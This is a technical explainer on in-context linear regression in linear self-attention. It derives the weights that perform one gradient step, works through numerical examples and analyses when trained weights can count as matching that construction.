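# Do trained linear self-attention layers have the weights of gradient descent?

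## In-context regression and linear attention

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to carry out a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with the translation prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a large language model completes with "dog". Since the weights stay fixed, any fitting to the examples must happen as the model computes its answer from the prompt.

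That computation is hard to study in language because nobody can say exactly what the best answer to a prompt is, or how much of it the model already had from its training data. Researchers have therefore studied linear regression, which has a known best answer, using a model small enough to analyze, a single attention layer with its one nonlinear function removed. A person can set the layer's weights by hand so that it performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The question is whether training, which adjusts the weights only to make predictions more accurate, produces the same weights.

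### The training task

In-context regression means predicting the output for a new input from example pairs in the same prompt, with the model's weights fixed. In one training task, a hidden vector w has d entries, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. There are n randomly drawn input vectors x_1, …, x_n, also with d entries, and each has the output y_i = w·x_i. The prompt contains the n context pairs (x_i, y_i) and one further input, the query x_query, but not w. The model returns a number ŷ, and its loss on this task is the squared error (ŷ − w·x_query)². Each task has a new w and new inputs.

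The distribution of w is the task prior, usually a standard normal. The input distribution varies more between studies. Garg and colleagues draw inputs from a standard normal distribution with d = 20. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses ten pairs in ten dimensions in most of its experiments, with each input entry uniform between −1 and 1. The theory in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) allows normal inputs with any covariance matrix, so the inputs can vary more in some directions than in others. The training outputs contain no noise in any of the three studies.

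A model could in principle do well by storing the hidden vectors from its training and using the one nearest to the new task's vector. Garg and colleagues checked this for a standard Transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Its training included 32 million hidden vectors, and using the best of them on a new task would still give an error of about 0.2, where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 context pairs and 0.0006 with 40, so it must have been computing something from the pairs rather than looking up a stored vector.

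### Attention with the softmax removed

A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, holds its input as a list of vectors, the tokens, and updates them layer by layer. Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, trained matrices turn each token e_i into a key k_i = W_K e_i, a value v_i = W_V e_i and a query vector q_i = W_Q e_i. (The query vector belongs to the mechanism and every token has one. It shares only its name with the query x_query.)

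To update token j, the layer takes the dot product of the query q_j with every key and rescales the results. The softmax function then exponentiates these numbers and divides each exponential by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The layer uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by a projection matrix P, and adds the result to e_j. This is called "self-attention" because the keys, values and queries all come from the same list of tokens.

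Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax. The dot product itself becomes the weight, which can then be negative, and the update is

e_j ← e_j + (1/n) P Σ_i v_i (k_i·q_j).

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, without the softmax, the terms can be regrouped to write the sum as (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_j. The layer builds the matrix in brackets from the prompt, then applies it to q_j as an ordinary layer applies a weight matrix. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea to networks of the early 1990s and use the older names "fast weights" for this matrix, which changes with every prompt, and "slow weights" for the trained matrices, which change only during training.

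Writing the keys, values and query vectors out in full gives the form that the weight comparisons use:

e_j ← e_j + (1/n) W_PV (Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ) W_KQ e_j, with W_KQ = W_Kᵀ W_Q and W_PV = P W_V.

The key-query product W_KQ determines how strongly tokens match, and the projection-value product W_PV determines what the layer writes into a token. The four original matrices affect the output only through these two products. The placement of the factor 1/n is a convention. Zhang and colleagues write it in front, as here, while von Oswald and colleagues put it inside P.

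In the basic set-up, each context pair becomes one concatenated token (x_i, y_i) with d + 1 entries, and the query becomes (x_query, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown output. After the update, the last entry of the query token is the prediction ŷ. Other token formats exist, and the choice of format matters.

With concatenated tokens, the layer can use the context pairs only through the matrix Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ, so their order makes no difference. The matrix has three parts: Σ x_i x_iᵀ, which describes how the inputs are spread; Σ y_i x_i, which describes how the outputs relate to the inputs; and the number Σ y_i². Von Oswald and colleagues leave the query token out of the sum in their derivation. Zhang and colleagues include it, which adds x_query x_queryᵀ to the first part and nothing to the other two, because the query token has a zero in place of its output.

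Removing the softmax is a real simplification, since language models in everyday use mostly keep it. Without the softmax, the layer's output is a polynomial in the entries of the tokens, which theorists can multiply out and average over tasks exactly. They still study the simplified layer for this reason. For example, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) drops the softmax, merges the key and query matrices into one, and reads the prediction from the same entry.

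### One gradient step, and two ways to solve the problem outright

Suppose somebody had to do the task by ordinary means. They would look for an estimate ŵ of the hidden vector with a small average squared error on the context pairs,

L(ŵ) = (1/2n) Σ_i (ŵ·x_i − y_i)².

Gradient descent starts from some ŵ and moves it a little in the direction in which L falls fastest. One step of size η replaces ŵ by

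ŵ − η∇L(ŵ) = ŵ − (η/n) Σ_i (ŵ·x_i − y_i) x_i.

From a start at ŵ = 0 the first term in the bracket vanishes, which leaves a new estimate of (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i and a prediction for the query of

ŷ = (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_query).

The prediction weights each known output in proportion to the dot product of its input with the query. Linear attention has the same form when the inputs are keys and the outputs are values, and the hand-built weights mainly assign them to these roles.

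For example, if w = (2, −1) and the context inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs are 2 and 1. The query (2, 1) has a true output of 3. Its dot products with the two inputs are 2 and 3, so one step with η = 1 gives the prediction (2·2 + 1·3)/2 = 3.5. This is much closer than the initial guess of 0 but still wrong, even though the two pairs determine w exactly.

Least squares does find it. Where gradient descent approaches the minimum of L by steps, least squares goes there directly with a formula. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the context inputs, and y the vector of outputs, so that Σ y_i x_i = Xy. Ridge regression is a close relative that minimises L(ŵ) + (λ/2)‖ŵ‖², where the added term penalises large estimates and λ > 0 sets how heavily. The three estimates differ only in what multiplies the vector (1/n)Xy:

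- one gradient step from zero: ŵ = η · (1/n)Xy
- least squares: ŵ = ((1/n)XXᵀ)⁻¹ · (1/n)Xy
- ridge regression: ŵ = ((1/n)XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ · (1/n)Xy

The inverse matrix corrects for how the inputs in the prompt happen to be distributed. If they lie mostly along one direction, the raw sum Xy overstates that direction, and the inverse scales it back. A single gradient step scales every direction by the same number η. In the small case above, least squares returns w itself and the prediction 3. With noiseless outputs, it recovers w whenever the inputs span all d dimensions, which random inputs from the usual distributions do once n reaches d. With fewer than d pairs, the inverse does not exist, and the convention is to take the shortest ŵ that fits. Ridge regression always has its inverse, and it is the better choice when the outputs contain noise. For very large λ, the term λI dominates XXᵀ, and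 the ridge estimate approaches (1/λ) · (1/n)Xy, which is one gradient step with a small step size.

One step is therefore a crude method. Garg and colleagues included the case η = 1 among their baselines, describing it as averaging the values y_i x_i. For standard normal inputs, its expected error on their scale is (d + 1)/n, which is 0.525 with 40 pairs in 20 dimensions. Their Transformer's error in that setting was 0.0006, so that large model does not compute a single plain gradient step. A single layer of linear attention can compute one gradient step, but no choice of weights makes it carry out least squares exactly. Its output is a polynomial of fixed degree in the tokens, and least squares requires a matrix inverse, which is not a polynomial.

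### Training the weights and fitting within a forward pass

Gradient descent comes into this subject twice, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

During training, an optimiser changes the entries of W_KQ and W_PV over many updates to lower the squared error on the query, averaged over tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues use Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, and generate new tasks for every update. The weights stay fixed after training.

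The other process takes place within a single forward pass, the computation that leads from one prompt to one prediction. Its data are the n context pairs, and it changes the estimate ŵ, which the layer never stores as a parameter or carries over to the next prompt. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) relates this to older work on meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. In that work, a programmer wrote an inner learning procedure and an outer one tuned its settings. In in-context learning, nobody writes the inner procedure. If one exists, it is implicit in the trained weights, as is its step size η, which training can set to whatever value works best on average.

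The regression task strongly favours some kind of inner procedure, because w is new every time and a model that ignores the context pairs can do no better than answer zero. In a later paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) say that the training regime "forces" in-context learning in this set-up, whereas in language models the ability emerges from training on next-token prediction.

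It is harder to find out which procedure a model has learned than how well it predicts. Two models can agree on every prediction tested but compute them differently. Von Oswald and colleagues raise this possibility about their own trained layer, after finding that its predictions agree with those of gradient descent. The difference matters for the claim that a trained network contains a learned optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "mesa-optimizer" and defines an optimiser by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. Weights that implement a gradient step are therefore stronger evidence for the claim than matching predictions.

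The question in this form dates from 2022. In August, Garg and colleagues set the regression task and measured accuracy. In November, Akyürek and colleagues asked which textbook method a trained Transformer resembles, mainly by measuring the distance between its predictions and each method's. On noiseless data, their 16-layer model came much closer to least squares than to one gradient step. In December, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that attention without the softmax has the same algebraic form as a layer after gradient updates. They then took pretrained language models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and compared their behaviour on six text-classification datasets with that of finetuned copies. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose paper first circulated the same month, instead reduced the model to one linear layer. With ten input dimensions and one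 output, the layer's two products of weight matrices are each 11 by 11, small enough to compare entry by entry with the hand-built ones.

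## The hand-built weights that perform one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that a linear self-attention layer with a single head (one key, one query and one value matrix) can have weights that change every token exactly as one gradient step on the context pairs would. The proof consists of writing down the matrices and multiplying them, and it is short enough to check by hand.

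### The matrices, multiplied out

A concatenated token has d input entries followed by one output entry, so each weight matrix splits into four blocks: d × d in the upper left, a column beside it, a row below it, and a single number in the corner. With a semicolon marking a new row of blocks, the weights are

W_K = W_Q = [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ]

W_V = [ 0, 0 ; w_0ᵀ, −1 ]

P = ηI

Here I is the identity matrix and w_0 is the vector from which gradient descent starts. (Von Oswald and colleagues also allow several outputs, in which case w_0 becomes a matrix W_0 and the −1 becomes −I.)

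Multiplying these into the tokens gives, in turn:

- the key of context pair i, W_K e_i = (x_i, 0), in which the output has disappeared
- the query vector of token j, W_Q e_j = (x_j, 0)
- their dot product, k_i·q_j = x_i·x_j
- the value of context pair i, W_V e_i = (0, w_0·x_i − y_i), which is the error that the starting vector makes on that pair

Putting these into the layer's update formula gives

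e_j ← (x_j, y_j) + (η/n) Σ_i (0, w_0·x_i − y_i) (x_i·x_j).

The inputs stay as they were. In the output entry, x_j appears in every term and comes out of the sum, which leaves the vector (η/n) Σ_i (w_0·x_i − y_i) x_i. This is η∇L(w_0), the step size times the gradient of the squared error on the context pairs. A gradient step changes the estimate by Δw = −η∇L(w_0), so the update is

e_j ← (x_j, y_j − Δw·x_j).

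The layer has changed the outputs and left the estimate where it was, which may look like the wrong way round. It comes to the same thing, because the error of the new estimate on pair j is

(w_0 + Δw)·x_j − y_j = w_0·x_j − (y_j − Δw·x_j).

Keeping w_0 and subtracting Δw·x_j from each output therefore gives the same errors and loss as moving the estimate. A second layer with the same weights would start from these errors and take the next gradient step.

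In terms of the two products that determine the layer's output, the construction is

W_KQ = [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ] and W_PV = [ 0, 0 ; ηw_0ᵀ, −η ].

With ten input dimensions and w_0 = 0, only 11 of the 242 entries in the two matrices are nonzero. Ten are ones on the diagonal of W_KQ, and the other is −η in the bottom right corner of W_PV.

### The starting vector and the flipped sign

The layer applies the same update to the query token, although the query's output is unknown. The update changes the number s in the token's output slot to s − Δw·x_query. Gradient descent would predict (w_0 + Δw)·x_query, in which the Δw term has a plus sign. No choice of s can change that sign, because s is set before the layer computes Δw. The result therefore has to be multiplied by −1, which gives −s + Δw·x_query. This equals the desired prediction only if s = −w_0·x_query. Von Oswald and colleagues point out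 that the multiplication needs no extra step in practice, since Transformers usually end with a projection matrix that can include the factor of −1.

Reversing the signs in W_PV and starting the slot at +w_0·x_query would avoid the flip, because the query's output entry would hold the prediction directly. But the context outputs would become y_j + Δw·x_j, with the correction added instead of subtracted, so another layer could not use them to take the next gradient step. This doesn't matter for a single layer, because nothing uses the updated context tokens.

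A nonzero w_0 is also why von Oswald and colleagues leave the query token out of the keys and values. The query token has −w_0·x_query in its slot, so its value would be 2w_0·x_query, and including it would add (2η/n)(w_0·x_query)‖x_query‖² to the slot. A gradient step on the context pairs has no such term, and the term would make the prediction nonlinear in x_query. When w_0 = 0, the term is zero and the query token can stay in the sum.

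Starting from w_0 = 0 makes most of this unnecessary. The slot then holds 0, giving the standard query token (x_query, 0), whereas any other start would require computing w_0·x_query beforehand and writing it into the prompt. Zero is also the natural guess when the hidden vectors are spread evenly around it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the result only for w_0 = 0. In their experiments, von Oswald and colleagues find that layers initialized with small weights behave as if w_0 were close to zero.

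### A worked example

This example uses the same two context pairs as the earlier one, x_1 = (1, 0), y_1 = 2 and x_2 = (1, 1), y_2 = 1, with w_0 = 0, η = 1 and a new query, (1, 2). The query token and its query vector are both (1, 2, 0).

| Context token | Key | Value | Dot product with the query vector | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 1 | −2 |
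| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | 3 | −3 |

The contributions add up to −5, and the factor η/n halves this to −2.5. The query token becomes (1, 2, −2.5), and flipping the sign gives the prediction 2.5.

Computing the gradient descent step directly gives the same result. The new estimate is (1/2)(2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)) = (1.5, 0.5), and its dot product with (1, 2) is 2.5. The outputs in the context tokens have also changed, to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 1 − 2 = −1, which are the remaining errors.

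The exact fit, w = (2, −1), predicts 0 for this query. The starting vector also predicted 0, so the step made this prediction worse. The step lowers the loss on the context pairs from 1.25 to about 0.31, but that does not guarantee a better prediction at every other input. This query lies mostly along the second coordinate, where the estimate after one step is 0.5 and the true value is −1.

When the starting weights are not zero, the query slot must hold the negative of the initial prediction. With w_0 = (1, 0), the errors on the two pairs are −1 and 0, and the slot starts at −1. The layer adds (1/2)(−1·1 + 0·3) = −0.5, so the slot becomes −1.5 and the prediction is 1.5. This is correct because one gradient step from (1, 0) leads to (1.5, 0), which gives the same prediction. If the slot had started at 0, the layer would have returned 0.5, which is only the change in the prediction.

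### A matrix in the key-query block

The identity block in W_KQ gives every input direction the same step size. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, put an arbitrary d × d matrix A in its place. Suppose that A also carries the step size, so that the corner of W_PV is simply −1. The weight on context pair i is then x_iᵀ A x_query instead of η(x_i·x_query), and from a zero start the prediction after the sign flip is

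ŷ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ A x_query = (−Aᵀ∇L(0))·x_query.

This is a gradient step in which a matrix, the preconditioner, multiplies the gradient. Setting A = ηI gives the plain step. A diagonal A gives each input coordinate its own step size, and off-diagonal entries let the gradient in one coordinate change the estimate in another. Ahn and colleagues write the step with A, although the multiplication gives Aᵀ; the two are equal when A is symmetric.

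A preconditioner can make a single gradient step fit one prompt exactly. In the worked example, the matrix (1/n)XXᵀ is [ 1, 0.5 ; 0.5, 0.5 ], and its inverse is [ 2, −2 ; −2, 4 ]. Using that inverse as A changes the one-step estimate from (1.5, 0.5) to (2, −1), the exact fit. Ahn and colleagues identify this choice, up to scale, with Newton's method, which corrects each step for the curvature of the loss.

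A is part of the layer's weights, so it stays the same for every prompt, while the ideal inverse depends on the prompt's inputs. Suppose the next prompt has the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the same hidden vector (2, −1). The plain step with η = 1 gives the estimate (1, −0.5). The matrix that was perfect for the previous prompt gives (3, −4), which is much further from the hidden vector. A fixed preconditioner can correct only for how inputs are spread across prompts in general, so the best choice of A depends on the distribution of the training tasks.

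### Fast weights and a longer construction

The fast-weight matrix of Schlag and colleagues is a direct precursor of Proposition 1, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. In the hand-built layer, multiplying this matrix by P and 1/n gives a matrix with a single nonzero row, −Δw, which is the gradient step with its sign reversed.

Schlag and colleagues had also seen that when a layer only adds, looking up a key that overlaps with another returns a mixture of both values, and that at most d keys can avoid overlapping in a space of d dimensions. In regression, this is the same defect as the missing inverse matrix. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, so one step cannot fit both outputs. If the inputs were d perpendicular vectors of length one, a single step of size n would fit all the outputs exactly.

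Schlag and colleagues' remedy was to modify the layer so that, before storing a new value, it looks up what the memory already returns for that key and stores only a fraction of the difference. The fraction is computed from the token. This is the delta rule, published by Widrow and Hoff in 1960, and each application is a gradient step on the squared error of one stored pair. Their linear attention layer therefore already learned by gradient steps inside its forward pass, though it needed an extra operation. In Proposition 1, all n errors are measured against the same w_0, so none depends on what the layer has stored so far, and plain addition is enough without that operation.

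The construction of Akyürek and colleagues takes a much longer route. It uses a standard Transformer, with the softmax and with the small feed-forward network (the MLP) that follows attention in each layer. They first show that one such layer can carry out any of four elementary operations: copying entries from one token to another, multiplying matrices, dividing by a number, and forming linear combinations. They then chain nine of these operations into a gradient step on a single context pair:

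1. copy the input x_i into the token that holds its output
2. compute the current prediction w·x_i
3. subtract y_i
4. multiply the error by x_i
5. write w into the token
6. include a weight-decay term, which shrinks the estimate a little
7. form the new estimate
8. copy it to the query's token
9. take its dot product with the query

With one layer per operation, processing a single pair takes nine layers, whatever the value of d. The pairs are processed one after another, so n pairs need a number of layers proportional to n. The construction in Proposition 1 processes all n pairs at once in one layer.

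Attention does little more than copy in this chain, and the MLPs do the arithmetic. Position codes with very large entries force the softmax to select a particular token, from which the layer copies. An MLP has no built-in multiplication, so the construction approximates it using the MLP's nonlinear function, the GeLU, which is roughly quadratic near zero. When a and b are small, GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is therefore close to a constant times ab. The construction scales the numbers down, applies this formula and scales the result back up. The error can be made as small as the machine's arithmetic allows.

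The longer construction is more realistic about the architecture. It keeps the softmax that Proposition 1 removes, and it stores the estimate explicitly, so later layers can use it for other purposes. It is much less useful for comparing weights, because it divides the computation among many layers in one particular way, and many other arrangements would perform the same arithmetic. It also needs large constants only to carry numbers through the softmax and the nonlinearities. Von Oswald and colleagues note that it is unclear whether training ever finds such weights. Their own construction gives a definite prediction for two small matrices.

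### Other names for the same formula

From a zero start, the prediction of the hand-built layer is

ŷ = Σ_i y_i k(x_i, x_query), with k(x, x′) = (η/n) x·x′.

This formula contains no loss, gradient or estimate of w. Statisticians would recognise it as a kernel smoother, a method that goes back to 1964 papers by Nadaraya and by Watson. A kernel smoother predicts the output at a new point by combining the known outputs, weighting each one by a kernel k, which measures how similar its input is to the new one. Here the kernel is linear. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that, for one layer, the gradient descent and kernel smoother descriptions are equivalent. They remain equivalent if an MLP m transforms the inputs first, in which case the kernel becomes m(x)·m(x′), again up to a constant.

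This smoother differs from the usual kind, which gives nearby points positive weights and divides by the sum of the weights, so its prediction lies between the smallest and largest known outputs. The linear kernel gives an input more weight the further it lies in the query's direction, and gives negative weight to inputs on the opposite side. In the worked example, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2, and the prediction of 2.5 exceeds both known outputs. The objection still holds, because an unusual kernel doesn't stop the method from being a smoother.

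One gradient step from zero doesn't determine which loss is being minimized. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, the change in the layer's output is a linear attention over its training inputs, whatever the loss. In *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, Ren and Liu (2023) trace this identity to work from 1964. They also describe a softmax attention layer as one gradient step on a loss that rewards a large dot product between prediction and target, with no squared error in it. For the regression task, the corresponding loss is −(1/n) Σ_i y_i (ŵ·x_i). Its gradient at ŵ = 0 is the same as that of the squared error, so the hand-built layer performs a step on either loss.

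Von Oswald and colleagues reply that the smoothing view is limited and "arises from looking only at a *single* self-attention layer". With several layers, each one changes the outputs that the next one receives, and the sequence reduces the squared error step by step. In the worked example, the remaining errors after one step are 0.5 and −1. A second gradient step on the squared error moves the estimate from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.25, 0). This lowers the prediction from 2.5 to 1.25, closer to the exact fit's prediction of 0. A second step on the dot-product loss would add the same vector again, raising the prediction to 5. Smoothing the original outputs a second time would leave it at 2.5.

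The reply works for deep networks, although a statistician could describe the second layer as smoothing the remaining errors and adding the result, which is the same computation. It does not work for a single layer, which can be described as either a gradient step or a kernel smoother. This ambiguity does not affect the comparison of weights, because the matrices are the same under either description. It does weaken the inference from a match in one layer to the claim that the layer contains an optimiser, since the match would be equally good evidence that the layer contains a kernel smoother.

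### Existence and training

A construction proves that suitable weights exist. If no weights let a linear attention layer perform a gradient step, there would be no point in looking for one in trained layers. But a construction is weak evidence about what training produces, because there are constructions for other methods too. Akyürek and colleagues give a second chain of layers that computes ridge regression by updating the inverse matrix one context pair at a time, but needs tokens whose size grows with d² instead of d. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs Transformers that carry out ridge regression, with least squares as a special case, to any desired precision. A large enough Transformer has weights for all of these methods, so the existence of weights for gradient descent gives no reason to expect training to produce it over the others.

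The single linear layer cannot run those rival algorithms, but almost all settings of its 242 numbers still do something other than a gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues say that their results concern what it takes to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm, and the same restriction applies to Proposition 1. Ahn and colleagues start from this gap between implementing and learning. A Transformer needs particular weights to carry out a particular algorithm, but in practice an optimiser finds its weights by training on random tasks with a non-convex loss, and it may settle on different ones.

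## When two sets of attention weights count as the same

The training loss depends on the weights only through the predictions, so training cannot favour the hand-built matrices over the infinitely many others that give the same predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues note that even the products W_KQ and W_PV have to match the construction only up to a rescaling. For a single layer and inputs of two or more dimensions, a short calculation shows that rescaling is the only way to change the entries that affect the predictions while keeping the predictions the same.

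### Three changes that cancel

Each of these changes alters the weights and leaves the layer's output exactly as it was:

- **Key and query basis.** Replace W_K by CW_K and W_Q by C⁻ᵀW_Q, where C is any invertible matrix and C⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. Then (CW_K)ᵀ(C⁻ᵀW_Q) = W_KᵀCᵀC⁻ᵀW_Q = W_KᵀW_Q.
- **Value and projection basis.** Replace W_V by BW_V and P by PB⁻¹, with B invertible. Then (PB⁻¹)(BW_V) = PW_V.
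- **Shared scale.** Multiply W_PV by a nonzero number s and divide W_KQ by it. Then (sW_PV)(Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ)(W_KQ/s) = W_PV(Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ)W_KQ.

A rotation is the simplest case of the first change. C⁻ᵀ then equals C, so the key and query vectors rotate together and their dot products stay the same. Rotating only one of them would change the dot products and therefore the layer's output.

The two basis changes also leave the output of ordinary attention unchanged, because the softmax receives only the dot products. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) gives the same one-line proof for the keys and queries in softmax attention. The shared scale applies only to linear attention, because no factor outside the softmax can undo a change of scale inside it. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves that the output of a single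 softmax layer completely determines both of the layer's products, unless that output is always zero.

Since s can be negative, a trained layer with −1 along the diagonal of the input block of W_KQ can be a perfect match, provided that the sign of W_PV is flipped too.

The basis changes explain why the raw matrices can look random. Neither W_K = [ 3, 1 ; 5, 2 ] nor W_Q = [ 2, −5 ; −1, 3 ] has any visible pattern, but W_KᵀW_Q is exactly the identity. Training usually starts from random matrices, and moving to a tidier basis does not lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar finding outside regression, that both products are nearly multiples of the identity in trained vision Transformers, which keep the softmax.

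Henry and colleagues also prove a converse. If the rank of W_KQ equals the number of rows in W_K, then any two factorisations of it differ only by a basis change. The hand-built layer narrowly fails this condition, because its W_KQ has rank d while its key and query matrices have d + 1 rows. Its factorisations can therefore differ in other ways. For example, W_K could be the full identity and W_Q the hand-built [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ]. This gives the same product, but no invertible C turns the hand-built W_K, which has rank d, into the identity, which has rank d + 1. This is another reason to compare the products rather than their factors.

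### From 484 numbers to 120

With ten input dimensions and square matrices, the count goes as follows.

| Numbers left | How they arise |
|---|---|
| 484 | four raw matrices, each 11 by 11 |
| 242 | the two products W_KQ and W_PV |
| 121 | the last row of W_PV (11) and the first ten columns of W_KQ (110) |
| 120 | the same entries, after fixing the shared scale |

Only 121 of the 242 entries in W_PV and W_KQ affect the prediction. The prediction is the last entry of the updated query token, so only the last row of W_PV matters. The last column of W_KQ has no effect because it multiplies the last entry of the query token, which is zero. The 121 entries that don't affect the prediction can take any values, so their trained values are not evidence about the algorithm. This holds only for a single layer that starts from w_0 = 0. In a deeper network, the next layer uses every entry of every updated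 token, and a nonzero w_0 makes the query's last entry nonzero.

If the layer's whole output mattered for arbitrary tokens, the count would be 241, which is the 242 entries minus one for scale. This matches Henry and colleagues' formula for the dimension of the set of functions that such a layer can compute. Their formula also covers layers whose keys have fewer entries than the tokens. With five-entry keys, W_KQ would have rank at most 5, so the layer could not carry out a plain gradient step in ten dimensions.

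### Why no other weights compute the step

Weights that differ by more than the changes known to be harmless might, in principle, still add up to a gradient step, even if their entries are very different. We can rule this out by writing the prediction as a polynomial in the context data and comparing coefficients.

Let (u, c) be the last row of W_PV, with the final sign flip already multiplied in, so that u has d entries and c is a number. Let the first d columns of W_KQ consist of a d × d block M with a row bᵀ below it. The prediction is then

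ŷ = (1/n) Σ_i (u·x_i + c y_i)(x_iᵀMx_query + y_i b·x_query).

For one gradient step from zero, this has to equal (1/n) Σ_i η y_i (x_i·x_query) for all data. Setting every context pair but one to zero leaves an equation for a single pair. (Random inputs are never exactly zero, but two polynomials that agree on an open region agree everywhere.) The output y_i = w·x_i can take any value for a given nonzero x_i, because w is arbitrary, so each power of y_i has to match separately:

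- no y_i: (u·x_i)(x_iᵀMx_query) = 0
- y_i: cM + ubᵀ = ηI
- y_i²: cb = 0

By the last condition, either c or b is zero. Suppose that c = 0. The middle condition becomes ubᵀ = ηI, which is impossible for d ≥ 2, since ubᵀ has rank at most 1 and ηI has rank d. So c is not zero and b is. The middle condition then gives M = (η/c)I, and the first forces u = 0. The only solutions are

(u, c) = (0, c), M = (η/c)I, b = 0,

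with c as the one free number. This is the hand-built layer after rescaling. If the layer includes the query token in its sum, the prediction gains the term (u·x_query)(x_queryᵀMx_query)/n, which contains no context data and vanishes when u = 0, so the conclusion stands.

The weights have so little freedom because they must satisfy many equations. For d = 10, the symmetric matrix Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ has 66 distinct entries and the query has ten, so the prediction has 660 coefficients. The 121 weights must make ten of these coefficients equal to one another and the other 650 zero.

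In one dimension, c = 0 gives a second solution, because the middle condition becomes ub = η, an equation between numbers. The first condition then gives M = 0. In this solution, the layer uses the outputs as keys and the inputs as values, the reverse of the hand-built assignment. Its prediction, (1/n) Σ_i (u x_i)(y_i b x_query), equals the hand-built layer's because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Henry and colleagues find more generally that when W_KQ and W_PV both have rank 1, the vector that forms the keys can change places with the one that forms the values.

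The derivation also works for a preconditioned step, with A in place of ηI. The result then depends on the rank of A instead of the number of input dimensions. The entries are again fixed up to one scale if A has rank 2 or more, but the exchanged solution exists in any dimension if A has rank 1.

### Rotating the keys and rotating the data

The phrase "the same up to rotation" can mean two things here, and only one of them is harmless. Rotating the keys and query vectors changes the raw matrices and leaves W_KQ alone. Rotating the data means replacing every input x by Rx, where R is a rotation matrix. For a layer to predict on the rotated data what it previously predicted on the original, its preconditioner has to change from A to RARᵀ, because

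(Rx_i)ᵀ(RARᵀ)(Rx_query) = x_iᵀAx_query.

On unrotated data, the layer with RARᵀ generally makes different predictions from the layer with A. For example, if A = [ 2, 0 ; 0, 1 ] and R is a quarter turn, then RARᵀ = [ 1, 0 ; 0, 2 ]. Given the single context pair x_1 = (1, 0), y_1 = 1 and the query (1, 0), the layer with A predicts 2 and the layer with RARᵀ predicts 1. So showing that a trained matrix equals RARᵀ for some rotation R is not enough to count its weights as the same as A.

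A multiple of the identity is the exception, since R(ηI)Rᵀ = ηI for every rotation or reflection R. No other matrix has this property, because reversing the sign of one coordinate forces the off-diagonal entries in that coordinate's row and column to be zero, and swapping two coordinates forces their diagonal entries to be equal.

Rotating the data is still useful in proofs. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) apply rotations to the training distribution in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. Standard normal inputs and hidden vectors have the same distribution after any rotation R, so certain averages S over tasks must satisfy S = RSRᵀ for every R and can only be multiples of the identity. This is a symmetry of the tasks, and it doesn't make any more sets of weights count as the same.

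### A general test, and what it needs from the data

Comparing coefficients works for any pair of linear attention layers. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) turns it into a test. Write V for a layer's projection-value product and Q for its key-query product. For output entry a, the test collects the numbers

V_aj Q_kℓ + V_ak Q_jℓ

for all j, k and ℓ, summed over heads if there are several. Two layers compute the same function exactly when all these numbers agree. The two terms appear together because Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ is symmetric, so its entries (j, k) and (k, j) can never be told apart. Distances between these numbers also give a way of measuring how far apart two layers are without first choosing a scale s, which is what von Oswald and colleagues do when they compare trained weights with their construction.

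The same paper gives a condition under which a dataset determines the function. If the products of token entries that the coefficients multiply are linearly independent over the dataset, then all weights with the lowest possible loss compute the same function on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. In experiments on associative memory, training recovered the true function when this condition held and reached spurious solutions when it did not.

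In-context regression does not meet the theorem's requirements, for two reasons. The first is that the query's last entry is always zero, so every product that contains it is zero too, and the condition fails. Dropping those products, which correspond to the last column of W_KQ, easily fixes this. The second reason is more serious. The theorem assumes that some layer of the given kind reproduces the training outputs exactly, and no linear attention layer can do that for regression. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* removes the assumption only for layers with at least as many heads as the square of the token size, which is 121 heads when d = 10. The general theorem therefore leaves open whether all the best single-head layers agree. Mahankali and colleagues settle this for standard normal inputs with a proof specific to the task. They show that weights reach the lowest loss exactly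 when they compute a gradient step with one particular η. By the derivation above, all such weights have the hand-built form up to scale, in the entries that affect the output.

### More heads and more layers

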